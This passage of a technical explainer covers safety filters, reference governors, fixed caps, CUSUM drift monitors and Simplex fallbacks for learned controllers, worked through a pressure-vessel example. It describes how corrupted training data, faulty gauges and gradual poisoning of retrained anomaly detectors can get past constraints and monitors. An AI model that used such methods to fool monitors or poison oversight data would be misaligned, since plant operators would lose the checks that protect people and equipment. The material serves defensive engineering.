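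Suppose the vessel's feed is 90 t/h, the requested feed is 104 t/h, and the governor has a correct model and a pressure ceiling of 11.7 bar. The governor allows half the requested increase (κ = 0.5), which brings the feed to 97 t/h. If pressure overshoots each rise by a fifth of that rise, moving directly to 97 t/h would produce a peak of 11.84 bar. The governor therefore raises the feed to about 95.8 t/h first (κ ≈ 0.42), then makes the remaining increase to 97 t/h in smaller steps.

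A 1991 result by Gilbert and Tan makes it possible to check constraints for all future times in a finite number of steps. *Modeling and Constraint-Aware Control of Pressure Dynamics in Water Electrolysis Systems* (2025) explains that, for a stable linear loop whose final value must stay slightly inside the limit, no new violation can appear after a certain number of steps. *Less Conservative Robust Reference Governors and Their Applications* (2024) proves that a governor that starts from an acceptable setpoint and state enforces the constraints at all later times, because keeping the old setpoint is always acceptable. Robust governors, such as the one in *CPU- and GPU-Based Parallelization of the Robust Reference Governor* (2025), also allow for disturbances.

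Retraining can invalidate that proof. *Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control* (2026) shows that after the prediction model changes, the current setpoint may no longer look safe, so the governor can't fall back on holding it (κ = 0). Suppose the feed is at 104 t/h when engineers correct the vessel's model, the controller's target is 102, and every feed from 102 to 104 breaks the limit under the corrected model. The classical governor can only choose feeds in that range, so it has no safe option. A plant that retrains its models needs a governor that can also move the setpoint outside the range between its current value and the target.

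The governor can fail to stop a wrong target if its predictions are wrong. With the corrupted vessel model, it predicts 11.7 bar at 104 t/h, picks κ = 1 and leaves the target unchanged. In *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025), an ordinary modelling error was enough to cause a violation. The governor for a simulated nuclear reactor used a fast approximate model that slightly under-predicted how the temperature responded while power was changing, and its output broke the constraint in the detailed simulator. Replacing the governor's calculation with a neural network makes it faster, but *A Machine Learning-Based Reference Governor for Nonlinear Systems* (2024) notes that the network's approximation errors remove the theoretical guarantee.

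### Slowing down near the limit

A control barrier condition restricts how quickly the plant may approach a limit. Let h be the distance to the limit, so that h = 12.0 − p for the vessel. The filter accepts an action only if the predicted next state satisfies

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) h(state),  0 < γ ≤ 1

The distance to the limit may therefore shrink by at most a fraction γ at each step. With γ = 0.2, a vessel at 11.0 bar may rise to 11.2, then 11.36, then 11.49, and never passes 12.0. With γ = 1, it may reach the limit in one step. The condition also applies to a plant that is already over the limit. At 12.4 bar, h is −0.4, and the next pressure must be 12.32 bar or less.

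*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter of this kind for industrial systems. Filters built on a precomputed set of safe states typically do nothing until the plant reaches the edge of the set. This one has a single parameter, similar in role to γ, that sets how early it intervenes. The guarantee requires disturbances of bounded size, and it covers the exact calculation but not the faster learned approximation that the paper also offers.

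A small γ can compensate for an inaccurate model if the live gauge is accurate. Suppose the vessel's pressure settles between steps and the filter's model predicts half the true pressure rise. If the filter allows a predicted rise of γh, the actual rise is 2γh and the remaining distance to the limit is (1 − 2γ)h, which is never negative for γ up to 0.5. The accurate gauge corrects h after every step, so the feed stops at or just below 100 t/h, where the pressure is 12.0 bar. With γ = 1, the filter allows the move from 90 to 104 t/h in one step. If the live gauge also shows only half the rise, the filter overestimates h at every step, and the feed reaches 104 t/h whatever the value of γ.

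The distance to a limit does not always work as h. A reactor can be 5 °C below its temperature limit and already certain to pass it, because the reaction is speeding up and the coolant takes minutes to act. No available action then satisfies the condition. Engineers need an h that also accounts for such trends. *Predictive control barrier functions for piecewise affine systems with non-smooth constraints* (2025) notes that, for nonlinear systems, it is hard to find one that still leaves the plant a large operating region.

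### Keeping a way back

A predictive safety filter avoids describing all the safe states in advance. At every step it searches for a path from the present state to somewhere known to be safe. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, set out the basic problem, in which u_L is the action the learned controller proposes:

minimise ‖u_L − u_0‖ over u_0, …, u_{N−1}

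subject to x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i),  x_i ∈ X,  u_i ∈ U,  x_N ∈ S

The path starts at the present state x_0, and the model f predicts each later state. X and U contain the permitted states and actions, and S contains states from which an existing controller can keep the plant safe indefinitely. The filter applies u_0 and solves the problem again at the next step. If the proposed action u_L begins a safe path, u_0 equals u_L, so the filter applies the proposed action unchanged. If the filter can't find a safe path, it follows the rest of the last one it found.

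In the vessel, S could be steady operation at 85 t/h or less. If the feed can fall by at most 3 t/h per step, getting from 97 t/h back to 85 takes at least four steps. The filter accepts 97 t/h only if it finds a plan that brings the feed back to 85 without breaking a limit on the way.

The simpler version in the 2018 paper adds a constraint that keeps the plan inside a region where engineers know the model is accurate. This constraint is the version's most useful protection against corrupted records, provided that verified tests define the region. For the vessel, the region could end at 97 t/h, where the step tests stopped. The fuller version uses an uncertain model fitted to data and narrows the permitted range to match the estimated uncertainty. Consistent false readings can make that estimate too small.

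Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor deviations from the model assumptions can make the filter fail. They add a relaxed version of the optimisation problem that always has a solution and guides the plant back after a violation. *Physical AI* (2026) lists what any safety filter needs in practice: recent estimates of the plant's state with justified error bounds, available corrective actions, and a fallback when the optimisation fails. A stuck pressure gauge breaks the first requirement even though its reading looks normal.

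In *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026), learned policies without a filter broke constraints in 0.6–7.0% of test runs, and the filtered version broke none. The tests were nominal, so they don't show how the filter would perform with a wrong model.

Results on physical equipment are scarcer. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) tested another kind of run-time filter on a remotely operated robot. In each of 12 attempts, the operator worked the correct switch and then deliberately steered towards the wrong one. The robot never accidentally touched the wrong switch or operated it, and the filter triggered an automatic return 11 times. With no failures in only 12 attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. The filter also enforced a limit on position, which is easier to verify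 than a limit on a pressure that depends on a process model.

### What each constraint depends on

The corrupted controller outputs a feed target of 104 t/h and predicts a pressure of 11.7 bar. Capping the pressure setpoint at 11.7 bar, 0.3 bar below the safe operating limit, has no effect because the controller's pressure target is already 11.7 bar. A cap based on the vessel's design calculations limits the feed to 98 t/h, and the true pressure is then 11.8 bar whether or not the live gauge is accurate.

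| Constraint | Depends on | Highest true pressure, training-only corruption | Highest true pressure, persistent corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed limit of 120 t/h | Pump specification | 12.4 bar | 12.4 bar |
| Pressure setpoint cap of 11.7 bar | The controller's own prediction | 12.4 bar | 12.4 bar |
| Reference governor fitted to the same archive | Corrupted records | 12.4 bar | 12.4 bar |
| Barrier condition, γ = 0.2, same model | Corrupted records and live gauge | 12.0 bar | 12.4 bar |
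| Feed cap of 98 t/h | Design calculation and feed meter | 11.8 bar | 11.8 bar |

On some plants, a local loop would adjust the feed to hold the pressure setpoint. That loop would bring the vessel back to 11.7 bar if the gauge were sound, but would hold it at 12.4 bar with the faulty gauge. The cap on the setpoint makes no difference in either case.

The feed cap can also fail. If the feed meter reads 5% low, a displayed 98 t/h is really about 103, which produces 12.3 bar. If a downstream pipe restricts the flow, as in the earlier extrapolation example, 98 t/h produces 12.2 bar. Warm weather could have a similar effect by weakening the cooling. Engineers therefore have to calculate the cap for the worst credible conditions, and they should check the meter against a mass balance. The cap can still be wrong, but its errors don't come from the pressure archive, so a single fault is less likely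 to defeat both the controller and the cap.

In the Trane trials, a controller learned to compensate for a disagreement between two sensors. Chilled water was not supposed to exceed 45 °F at the master supply sensor. A sensor inside the chiller read 2 °F higher than the master sensor, so when the chiller was set to 45 °F, the master sensor read 43 °F. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which the researchers present as a successful correction for poor calibration. That is right if the master sensor was accurate. If it read 2 °F low, the water was actually at 47 °F and over the limit, while every check based on that sensor passed. A fixed cap of 45 °F on the chiller setpoint would have prevented this, but it would have overcooled the water if the master sensor was right. At one of the two sites, chiller setpoints were allowed to go as high as 52 °F.

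Independence also depends on who can change the limits. The caps belong in the local control system, where neither the learned controller nor the retraining program can write to them, and changing one should require the same approval as changing a trip setting. CISA recommends safety thresholds and readings from alternative sensors where AI actively updates control logic. It adds that the thresholds can shift from setpoints to anomaly detection as a plant's processes mature. Dropping the fixed caps for safe operating limits at that stage would be a mistake, because a detector fitted to plant records can reproduce errors in those records.

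Some filters account for live sensors that an attacker has altered. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024) works out every state the plant could be in, given the readings, and derives conditions under which the plant stays safe in all of them. *Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems* (2024) looks for an action that is safe under every assumed pattern of faulty sensors, and cautions that there may be none. If two gauges on the vessel read 11.7 and 12.4 bar, cutting the feed is safe whichever is right. If one gauge shows a tank nearly full and another nearly empty, raising the outflow could run the pump dry and lowering it could make the tank overflow, so someone has to check the level in person.

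### A margin for gauge error

If a gauge may read low by up to ε, the true pressure can be as high as the reading plus ε. To keep the true pressure within the limit, the controller must keep

reading ≤ limit − ε

The vessel's pressure rises by 0.10 bar for each t/h of feed, so every 0.1 bar of margin reduces the feed by 1 t/h. If the calibration records show that the gauge can read 0.4 bar low, the highest permitted reading is 11.6 bar. With an accurate gauge, that limits the feed to 96 t/h instead of 97. If the plant also needs its existing 0.3 bar for overshoot and disturbances, the limit drops to 11.3 bar and the feed to 93 t/h. The loss is then 4 t/h, about 4% of output, or 32,000 tonnes over a year of 8,000 operating hours.

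ε must be based on the gauge's error near the limit. The gauge that registers half of any rise above 11.0 bar is accurate at 11.0 but reads 0.5 bar low when the true pressure is 12.0. With ε = 0.4, the controller could hold a reading of 11.6 while the vessel was at 12.2 bar. With ε = 0.5, it would stop at a reading of 11.5, when the true pressure was exactly 12.0. The rule must apply to the live reading as well as to the controller's predictions, because a gauge's calibration history does not bound errors that entered the archive later.

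Better instruments recover some of the lost output. If the gauge drifts steadily by 0.4 bar a year, calibrating it every three months reduces ε to 0.1 bar and recovers 3 t/h. Operators can also fit three gauges on separate taps and control to the highest reading, which is safe as long as at least one gauge doesn't read low. With random noise of 0.1 bar in each gauge, the highest of three reads about 0.08 bar too high on average, which lowers output by less than 1 t/h. But a gauge that fails high would cut production unnecessarily.

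*A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty* (2025) treats the margin on each constraint as something to optimise. In its predictive filter for an antibody production process, the designers choose margins that limit violations without being too conservative. That trade-off suits product quality, where an occasional violation ruins a batch. For a pressure limit, the worst credible gauge error is a better basis for the margin. No margin of this kind covers deliberate tampering with the live signal, because an attacker can choose an error larger than ε.

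### Do tight caps remove the benefit of learning?

Operators and project sponsors often object that a controller confined to a narrow range can't find anything new, and they are partly right. If the vessel ran at 90 t/h before the project, the best safe target of 97 t/h is a gain of 7 t/h. A cap of 98 t/h allows all of that gain, but a cap of 93 t/h, based on a rough and very cautious calculation, would remove 4 t/h of it. The further rise from 97 to 104 t/h was never a benefit, because it depended on running the vessel beyond its limit.

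Gamble and Gao expected Google's narrow operating range to reduce the savings and planned to widen it later. Savings still reached about 30%. A numerical study, *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility* (2026), found that adding a safety filter lowered performance only slightly. The filtered controller cut costs by 64.5% compared with a rule-based one and improved comfort by 45.5%. However, the filter enforced commitments to shift energy demand, not limits on what equipment can bear.

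A restriction that hurts performance sometimes has little to do with safety. The filter in *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* had a strict cost test as well as safety checks, and the learned proposals passed only 35.7% of the time on a simulated vehicle and 4.4% on a robot arm. Relaxing the cost test raised these rates to 98.3% and 97.1%, and the convergence proof still held.

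In the Trane trials, the Google and DeepMind researchers compared the controller with the conventional rules and found that some constraints were too tight, because the rules had taken actions the controller was not allowed to take. They worked with Trane to relax those constraints. That approach is reasonable for comfort and efficiency limits, but past operation without a trip is weak evidence that a pressure limit can be safely relaxed.

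An owner can also direct the learning to variables that don't threaten a limit. In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025), the algorithm adjusts only the parameters of an operating recipe that experts wrote for a batch polymerisation reactor. In simulation it came close to the best possible performance with much less data than ordinary reinforcement learning, but the researchers haven't yet tested it on a plant. In the vessel, the controller could adjust the catalyst and temperature settings within fixed ranges to try to save energy, while the feed stayed under its cap.

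The most profitable target usually lies on a constraint, so a good controller will keep hitting a correct cap all year. Frequent hits therefore don't show that the cap is too tight. Evidence for raising it must come from outside the controller's records, such as a calibration at higher pressure, a step test with a reference gauge, or a better design calculation. Raising the cap from 98 to 99 t/h would put the vessel at 11.9 bar, where a feed meter error of just over 1% would be enough to take it past the limit.

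## Which monitors notice drift, and do they notice in time?

A monitor raises an alarm when the plant or the controller stops behaving as engineers expect, but it does not change the controller's targets. The alarm is useful only if it leaves time to act. In the vessel example, the corrupted controller would raise the feed from 90 to 104 t/h, but the true pressure reaches the safe operating limit of 12.0 bar at 100 t/h, so someone has to learn of the problem before the feed reaches that rate.

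### Adding up small residuals

The most direct quantity to watch is the residual, here the gauge's reading minus the model's prediction. If the error is only in the training records, the residual grows by 0.05 bar for every t/h above 90. At 92 t/h it is 0.1 bar, which operators could easily blame on noise or warm weather.

A detector that judges each reading separately needs a threshold above ordinary variation, so it raises no alarm while the drift is small. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for detectors in reinforcement learning, includes a gradual drift modelled on machine wear. The early stage of this drift is almost impossible to tell from normal running, which favours tests that accumulate evidence across readings. Single-reading detectors do much better when the plant switches abruptly to new conditions.

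The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, accumulates evidence by adding up residuals:

S ← max(0, S + residual − allowance)

The allowance is the largest gap between a reading and its prediction that engineers are prepared to ignore. S rises at every update while the residual is above the allowance and falls back toward zero while it is below. The alarm sounds when S reaches a threshold. This sum detects only readings above the prediction, so a second sum with the sign reversed covers readings below it.

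*Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) sets the allowance from the statistics of the residual, then the threshold from the acceptable false-alarm rate. It sums the size of the residual, which is never negative, so if the allowance is too small, the running sum S will reach any threshold even on a healthy plant. *Time Constant* (2024) uses half the standard deviation as its allowance. It monitors how equipment responds by applying the test to the time that pumps and valves take to switch on or off in the SWaT water-treatment testbed.

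For the vessel, suppose the allowance is 0.1 bar, the alarm threshold is 1.0, and the test uses hourly averages without noise. The feed steps up by 1 t/h at the start of each hour. S stays at zero for two hours, then rises each hour to 0.05, 0.15, 0.30, 0.50, 0.75 and 1.05. The alarm comes at hour 8, when the feed is 98 t/h and the pressure is 11.8 bar. The vessel would reach its limit at hour 10.

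If the feed rises by 3 t/h each hour instead, S rises to 0.05, 0.25, 0.60 and then 1.10. The alarm sounds at hour 4, after the vessel has passed its limit, when the feed is 102 t/h and the pressure is 12.2 bar.

### Detection time and time to the limit

The same detector, with the same settings, is therefore adequate at one rate of climb and too late at another:

| Feed increase each hour | Alarm | True pressure at the alarm | Vessel reaches or passes 12.0 bar |
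|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 t/h | Hour 13 | 11.65 bar | Hour 20 |
| 1 t/h | Hour 8 | 11.8 bar | Hour 10 |
| 2 t/h | Hour 5 | 12.0 bar | Hour 5 |
| 3 t/h | Hour 4 | 12.2 bar | Hour 4 |
| 14 t/h, in one step | Hour 2 | 12.4 bar | Hour 1 |

A faster climb brings the alarm sooner but at a higher pressure. If the residual grows by g each hour, its value at the alarm is roughly

allowance + √(2 × threshold × g)

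so quadrupling the rate of climb doubles the part of the residual above the allowance. Slowing down helps only up to a point. Below 92 t/h the residual is smaller than the allowance, and this test would not notice it however long the plant stayed there.

Engineers have to design the rate limit and the detector together, allowing for the time staff need to respond. With a rate limit of 1 t/h per hour, the alarm comes two steps before the operating limit. With a rate limit of 0.5 t/h per hour, it comes seven steps before, which gives a night shift time to call an engineer.

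A pause can work better than a steady, slow climb. Suppose the controller may raise the feed by 3 t/h each hour but has to wait at 96 t/h. The residual there is 0.3 bar, so S grows by 0.2 every hour and passes 1.0 at hour 6, at a pressure of 11.6 bar. The alarm comes earlier and at a lower pressure than with a steady climb of 1 t/h. The pause has to be at a feed where the residual already exceeds the allowance, so waiting at 91 t/h would not reveal the drift.

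*Control Barrier Function based Attack-Recovery with Provable Guarantees* (2022) points out that if a check is placed at the limit itself, any measurement error or delay in the response allows a violation. The paper's detector checks the system some distance inside the limit and lets the system move closer only if its rate of approach stays bounded.

Some violations trigger no alarm. In a mathematical model of an attacked control system, *A Formal Approach to Physics-Based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems (Extended Version)* (2019) found a probability of about 0.67 that the system would reach an unsafe state shortly after the attack ended, but only about 0.13 that there would be an alarm by then.

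### When the gauge has the same error

With persistent corruption, the gauge shows only half of any pressure rise above 11.0 bar, so its readings match the model's at every feed rate. S stays at zero, and changing the threshold or slowing the climb makes no difference. The next table shows which monitors would still raise an alarm if a rate limiter let the feed rise by 1 t/h each hour towards the 104 t/h the controller requests.

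| Monitor | Training-only corruption | Persistent corruption |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM on reading minus prediction | Hour 8, 11.8 bar | No alarm |
| CUSUM on the difference between two gauges | No alarm | Hour 8, 11.8 bar |
| Requested feed compared with the 98 t/h design cap | Hour 1, 11.1 bar | Hour 1, 11.1 bar |
| Overrides by a reference governor fitted to the same records | No alarm | No alarm |
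| Small feed change, measured by the plant's own gauge | Alarm, if the test is above 90 t/h | No alarm |

The second row assumes an accurate gauge on a separate tap. The difference between the two gauges grows by 0.05 bar for each t/h, as the residual did in the training-only case, so the same test gives the same alarm times. With training-only corruption, both gauges are right and agree, so comparing them does not detect the corruption. Since staff don't know which kind of corruption they have, it makes sense to monitor both the residual and the difference between the gauges.

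Agreement between instruments is weaker evidence if an attacker may be involved. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) argues that redundant sensors protect against faults but not targeted attacks, because related sensors usually share a location and protection, and often a supplier. Two gauges are harder to falsify together if they are of different makes and wired to different systems.

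### Watching what the controller asks for

The requested target gives the earliest warning in the table because it is available before the plant moves. A rate limiter that allows only 91 t/h in the first hour still receives the request for 104 t/h. If the software logs that request and compares it with the design cap, the alarm comes while the vessel is at 11.1 bar. Some controllers, however, move in small steps even without a limiter and never request a distant target. The first request above 98 t/h would then come at hour 9, with the vessel at 11.9 bar if the cap did not block the request.

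CISA recommends establishing safe operating bounds for devices to detect drift, and a known good state to judge the system against. Like the caps, the bound has to be on the vessel's feed, because the pressure target stays at 11.7 bar throughout.

A trend in the targets can't prove that anything is wrong. A controller trained on correct data would also raise the feed, from 90 to 97 t/h, so a trend alarm at 95 t/h would sound for it as well as for the controller trained on corrupted data. Engineers can best use the alarm as a reason to check the gauge or run a step test before the feed rises further. The alarm is more informative if they compare targets chosen under similar conditions, since changes in weather or prices can legitimately move the targets.

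The override rate is the share of proposed actions that a constraint changes or rejects. Its normal value varies between systems. In *LabGuard* (2026), which tested safety monitors on simulated laboratory tasks, interventions stayed at or below 0.5%. *BALLAST* (2026), a learned defence for industrial control systems, still had about 10% of its actions blocked once its policy had settled. Each plant therefore needs its own baseline, and a change from it is the warning sign. The size of the override also matters. Trimming 98.2 t/h to 98 once an hour is routine, but trimming 104 to 98 means the controller's model of the vessel is very different from the one behind the cap.

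A rising override rate may also mean that the filter is faulty. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) compared several learned filters in batches of 50 trials. One filter took control too often, and 22% of its trials ended in a violation, compared with 2% for a better filter and 46% with no filter. Someone who judged the filters by how often they intervened could have mistaken the overactive one for the most careful.

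These monitors depend on logs that record the proposed action separately from the one the plant carried out. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) warns that frequent corrections can otherwise hide an unsafe policy. *Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) describes a safety layer at an air-handling plant that checks every command from an AI agent against permitted ranges, step sizes and hourly limits. It reads each value back after writing it and logs all commands, accepted or refused. CISA also advises owners to log the inputs and outputs of AI components and to give the AI a different identity in the log from those of people and ordinary machines. Investigators can then tell whether the AI, a person or another machine changed a setpoint.

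Poor logs can create new corrupted data. Suppose the cap reduces a request for 104 t/h to 98 t/h, the pressure settles at 11.8 bar, and the historian stores the original request with that pressure. The next version of the controller then learns that 104 t/h produces 11.8 bar, which is inside the limit, so the cap appears unnecessary. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this failure in general terms and recommends recording both the executed action and the intervention.

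### Small deliberate setpoint changes

When a plant runs at constant setpoints, a monitor may be unable to tell a false reading from a steady true one. In *Revealing Ongoing Sensor Attacks in Industrial Control System via Setpoint Modification*, Dai, He and colleagues add small random changes to the setpoints and check whether the measurements follow. An attacker who controls only the sensor doesn't know about the changes, so they can't imitate the response.

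The researchers tested the idea on the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant, which has 41 process variables. The reactor level normally varied around 65% with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and they scaled their changes to that variation. They changed the setpoint every hour and trained five anomaly detectors on 72 hours of normal operation. They then ran nine attacks on the level sensor. The table shows the average results for one detector, TranAD. AUC measures how well a detector ranks attack readings above normal ones, where 50% is no better than guessing.

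| What the controller receives | AUC, fixed setpoint | AUC, changing setpoint | Hours to first alert, fixed | Hours to first alert, changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The past average, after a blocked signal | 92.5% | 93.1% | 3.57 | 3.68 |
| Readings from 4 to 17 hours earlier | 87.1% | 98.5% | 5.71 | 1.42 |
| Invented readings with a similar spread | 95.2% | 99.6% | 2.63 | 0.62 |

The changes helped most against replayed readings, where the first alert came more than four hours sooner, and made almost no difference against blocked signals. Running costs rose from $113.92 to $113.94 an hour, or about 0.02%. The paper gives 2.42%, which doesn't match these numbers.

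The time to first alert can mislead on its own. Isolation forest, a simpler detector, first alerted on the invented readings after only 0.23 hours with a fixed setpoint. But its F1 score, which penalises both missed attacks and false alarms, was 9%, so the quick alert may have been luck.

The benefit was smaller when the attacker could choose any of several sensors. Dai and colleagues then varied all seven setpoints at once, by smaller amounts, and tested 15 attacks. The average AUC rose from 62.9% to 68.9%, which is still poor, and four of the attacks became harder to detect.

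All of these attacks stopped the reading from tracking the plant's current state. A gauge that always reads 0.4 bar low still tracks it, so its response to a setpoint change looks perfect, as it would in a step test. Setpoint changes are therefore a good test for stuck, delayed or replayed signals but a poor one for calibration errors.

The paper also proves that the method detects any sensor that reports false readings in a linear plant. The proof assumes that the first reading is correct, so it does not cover a gauge that was already faulty when the test began. It also relies on averages over an unlimited time, so it sets no limit on how long detection takes.

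Near a limit, random changes also use up some of the safety margin. Dai and colleagues allow owners to exclude setpoints that are critical to safety, but those are the ones a defender most wants to check. For the vessel, engineers could make only downward changes to the feed. Lowering it from 97 to 95 t/h should reduce the pressure by 0.2 bar, while the corrupted model predicts a reduction of 0.1 bar. A downward step therefore tests the gain just as well as an upward step, and it moves the vessel away from its limit.

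### Monitors that learn from the same plant

Many monitors are themselves models fitted to plant records, so corrupted data can make them classify drift as normal. This can happen when engineers first train a monitor or each time they retrain it.

Ozbek and colleagues studied the first case in their SWaT experiment, using three kinds of contamination at four rates, from 1% to 10%. The next table gives the F1 scores of six of their detectors with clean training data and in the worst of the 12 combinations.

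| Detector | F1, clean training data | F1, worst contamination | Attacks missed, clean training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder (neural network) | 0.88 | 0.44 | 20% |
| Local outlier factor | 0.88 | 0.22 | 14% |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.85 | 0.20 | 23% |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.81 | 0.75 | 29% |
| Principal component analysis | 0.81 | 0.77 | 31% |
| Isolation forest | 0.73 | 0.73 | 42% |

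An owner who chose the detector with the best score on clean data would have picked one that got worse when trained on corrupted data. Local outlier factor and nearest neighbour compare a reading with the training records closest to it, so a few attack records labelled as normal can make similar attacks look ordinary. Principal component analysis summarises the whole dataset, and a few bad records change that summary much less. Isolation forest did not get worse, but it missed 42% of attacks even when trained on clean data, so stability alone is not enough reason to choose a detector.

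These results may be optimistic. The researchers set every alarm threshold on clean data that included labelled attacks, which few plants have.

Retraining can also teach a detector to accept gradual changes. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tested autoencoders, neural networks that compress a set of readings and then reconstruct it. A large reconstruction error raises an alarm. They retrained the detector on new data that had raised no alarm, while shifting false readings step by step towards a planned attack. For six of ten SWaT attacks, they found no false readings that would make the detector accept even a reduced version. The other four succeeded only at reduced size. Giving the detector two more related sensors stopped three of those, and lowering its alarm threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 stopped the fourth.

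Kravchik and Shabtai concluded that such detectors are hard to manipulate, but later in 2020 Kravchik and colleagues reported that gradual poisoning could work against them on real plant data. The first result is therefore not a reason to leave retraining unsupervised. The smallest attack in the first study's SWaT results was a quarter of the sensor's normal range. For a pressure that normally varies over 4 bar, that is 1 bar, so those results do not cover the 0.7 bar error that takes the vessel past its limit.

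A retrained monitor can miss an ordinary gauge fault, even with no attacker involved. Suppose a local loop holds the vessel's reading at 11.7 bar, and the gauge begins to drift low by 0.4 bar a year. The loop keeps adding feed to maintain the reading, and the true pressure passes the 12.0 bar limit after nine months. A correct model fitted before the drift began would predict a higher pressure at the increased feed than the gauge shows. The gap reaches the allowance of 0.1 bar after three months, and the sum for low readings raises an alarm about nine days later, when the vessel is at roughly 11.8 bar. If the plant instead refits the model every month to the latest readings, the gap never grows much beyond 0.03 bar, so S stays at zero even as the vessel passes its limit.

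Keeping one monitor fixed avoids this, but that monitor goes out of date as the plant changes, just as frozen reference data does. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) describes schemes that update their limits only after an operator has classified the new data as normal. That judgment is difficult when the plant keeps changing, and repeated resets can delay detection or tie the monitor to an outdated reference. According to the review, a detected change also doesn't prove that the model is no longer good enough for its task. Someone still has to check how the change affects the plant.

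### False alarms

The worked example had no noise. Suppose the hourly residuals on a healthy plant are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.2 bar. The allowance of 0.1 is then half the standard deviation, as in *Time Constant*, and a threshold of 1.0 gives a false alarm about every 39 days on average. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would catch the climb of 3 t/h each hour at 11.9 bar, just inside the limit, but would give a false alarm about every three days. Real residuals often stay high or low for hours because of weather or fouling, which makes false alarms more frequent.

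CISA tells owners to compare the expected number of false alarms with how often real faults occur. A monitor that raises one false alarm every 39 days produces about nine a year. If a dangerous drift occurs once in five years, only about one alarm in 46 is real. Twenty of these monitors would produce a false alarm every two days, and operators would soon learn to acknowledge them without looking. CISA lists this load on operators as a separate risk, because false alarms distract people and can lead to further mistakes or unnecessary shutdowns. It suggests showing the monitoring on screens that operators already use. In its example of a maintenance system, false alarms must be rare and each alarm must provide context.

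The vessel's operator would benefit from seeing the requested feed, both gauge readings and the pressure from the design calculation. If both gauges read 11.8 bar and the calculation predicts 11.4, the operator has a reason to stop the pressure from rising further, which an "anomaly score" of 0.93 would not provide.

False alarms do more harm when they trigger an automatic response. *Combining Switching Mechanism with Re-Initialization and Anomaly Detection* (2024) counts them as extra attacks because they affect performance in the same way. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) reports no false alarms on fault-free runs. In the same experiment, 83 of 180 faulty runs left the safe region when nothing intervened. The tests were on robots and small test systems, which lack the slow seasonal changes of a chemical plant.

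People usually respond to too many alarms by raising the threshold, but *Who Improves the Robot?* warns that doing this merely to reduce interventions can hide declining safety. For the vessel, doubling the threshold to 2.0 would reduce false alarms to about one in 16 years under the same assumptions, but at a rate of 1 t/h each hour it would delay the alarm from hour 8 to hour 11, when the pressure is 12.1 bar. If the controller has to pause at 96 t/h for at least nine hours, the higher threshold still triggers the alarm at 11.6 bar, also at hour 11.

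## What protects the plant when constraints and monitors both fail?

A wrong target can get past the caps without any monitor raising an alarm in time. The plant then needs a way to take the learned controller out of service while the process is still recoverable. If that fails too, a separate safety system can shut the equipment down, and a relief valve can release the pressure. None of these responds to a target held just below the trip point, so owners also need limits and inspections that catch slow damage.

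### Falling back to a simple controller

The Simplex architecture pairs a complex controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers understand well. A switching program decides which of them runs the plant. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives sorting as an example. Engineers can safely use a fast, unverified sorting program if a checker confirms every result and a slow, verified one takes over whenever the result is wrong or late.

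Often nobody can tell whether a control command is the right one, so the switching program checks only whether the simple controller could still recover the plant after the command. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose backup controller uses control laws developed for the older 747. Its more complex normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the backup can stabilise.

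The switch has to come early enough for the fallback to work. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) uses two regions, one in which the main controller works safely and a safe operating region that the plant must never leave. When the plant leaves the first region, the backup must take over before it leaves the second. For a steadily rising pressure, the latest safe switching point is

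switching pressure = limit − rate of rise × time the fallback needs

Suppose the vessel's pressure is rising by 0.05 bar a minute and the fallback needs four minutes to stop the rise. With a limit of 12.0 bar, the switch to the fallback must happen at 11.8 bar or below. If the gauge registers only half of any rise above 11.0 bar, it reads 11.8 when the true pressure is 12.6, so the switch happens far too late. At a steady 104 t/h, the gauge reads 11.7 and the switch never happens. A second trigger based on the requested feed would avoid this, since it doesn't use the pressure gauge.

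The fallback also must not share the fault that made it necessary. A simple loop that holds the faulty gauge's reading at 11.7 bar would leave the vessel at 12.4 bar. Holding the feed at 85 t/h would bring the pressure down to 10.5 bar whatever the gauge reads. A second learned controller would be a poor fallback if it were trained on data from the same archive. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that redundant computing remains vulnerable to correlated faults and design mistakes, which is a reason to use different algorithms or sensors.

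Sha lists three properties that engineers have to verify: faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the fallback, the fallback runs on time, and it works correctly under every fault in an agreed list. The proof covers a gauge that reads low only if that fault is on the list.

A fallback that can recover the plant only from a small range of conditions will often interrupt the learned controller. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) addresses this with a system that switches between several fallback controllers and calculates the recoverable region for the current conditions. The system, designed for mobile robots, stayed safe under injected faults. A process plant could similarly use different fallback targets for summer and winter.

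### Handing over control

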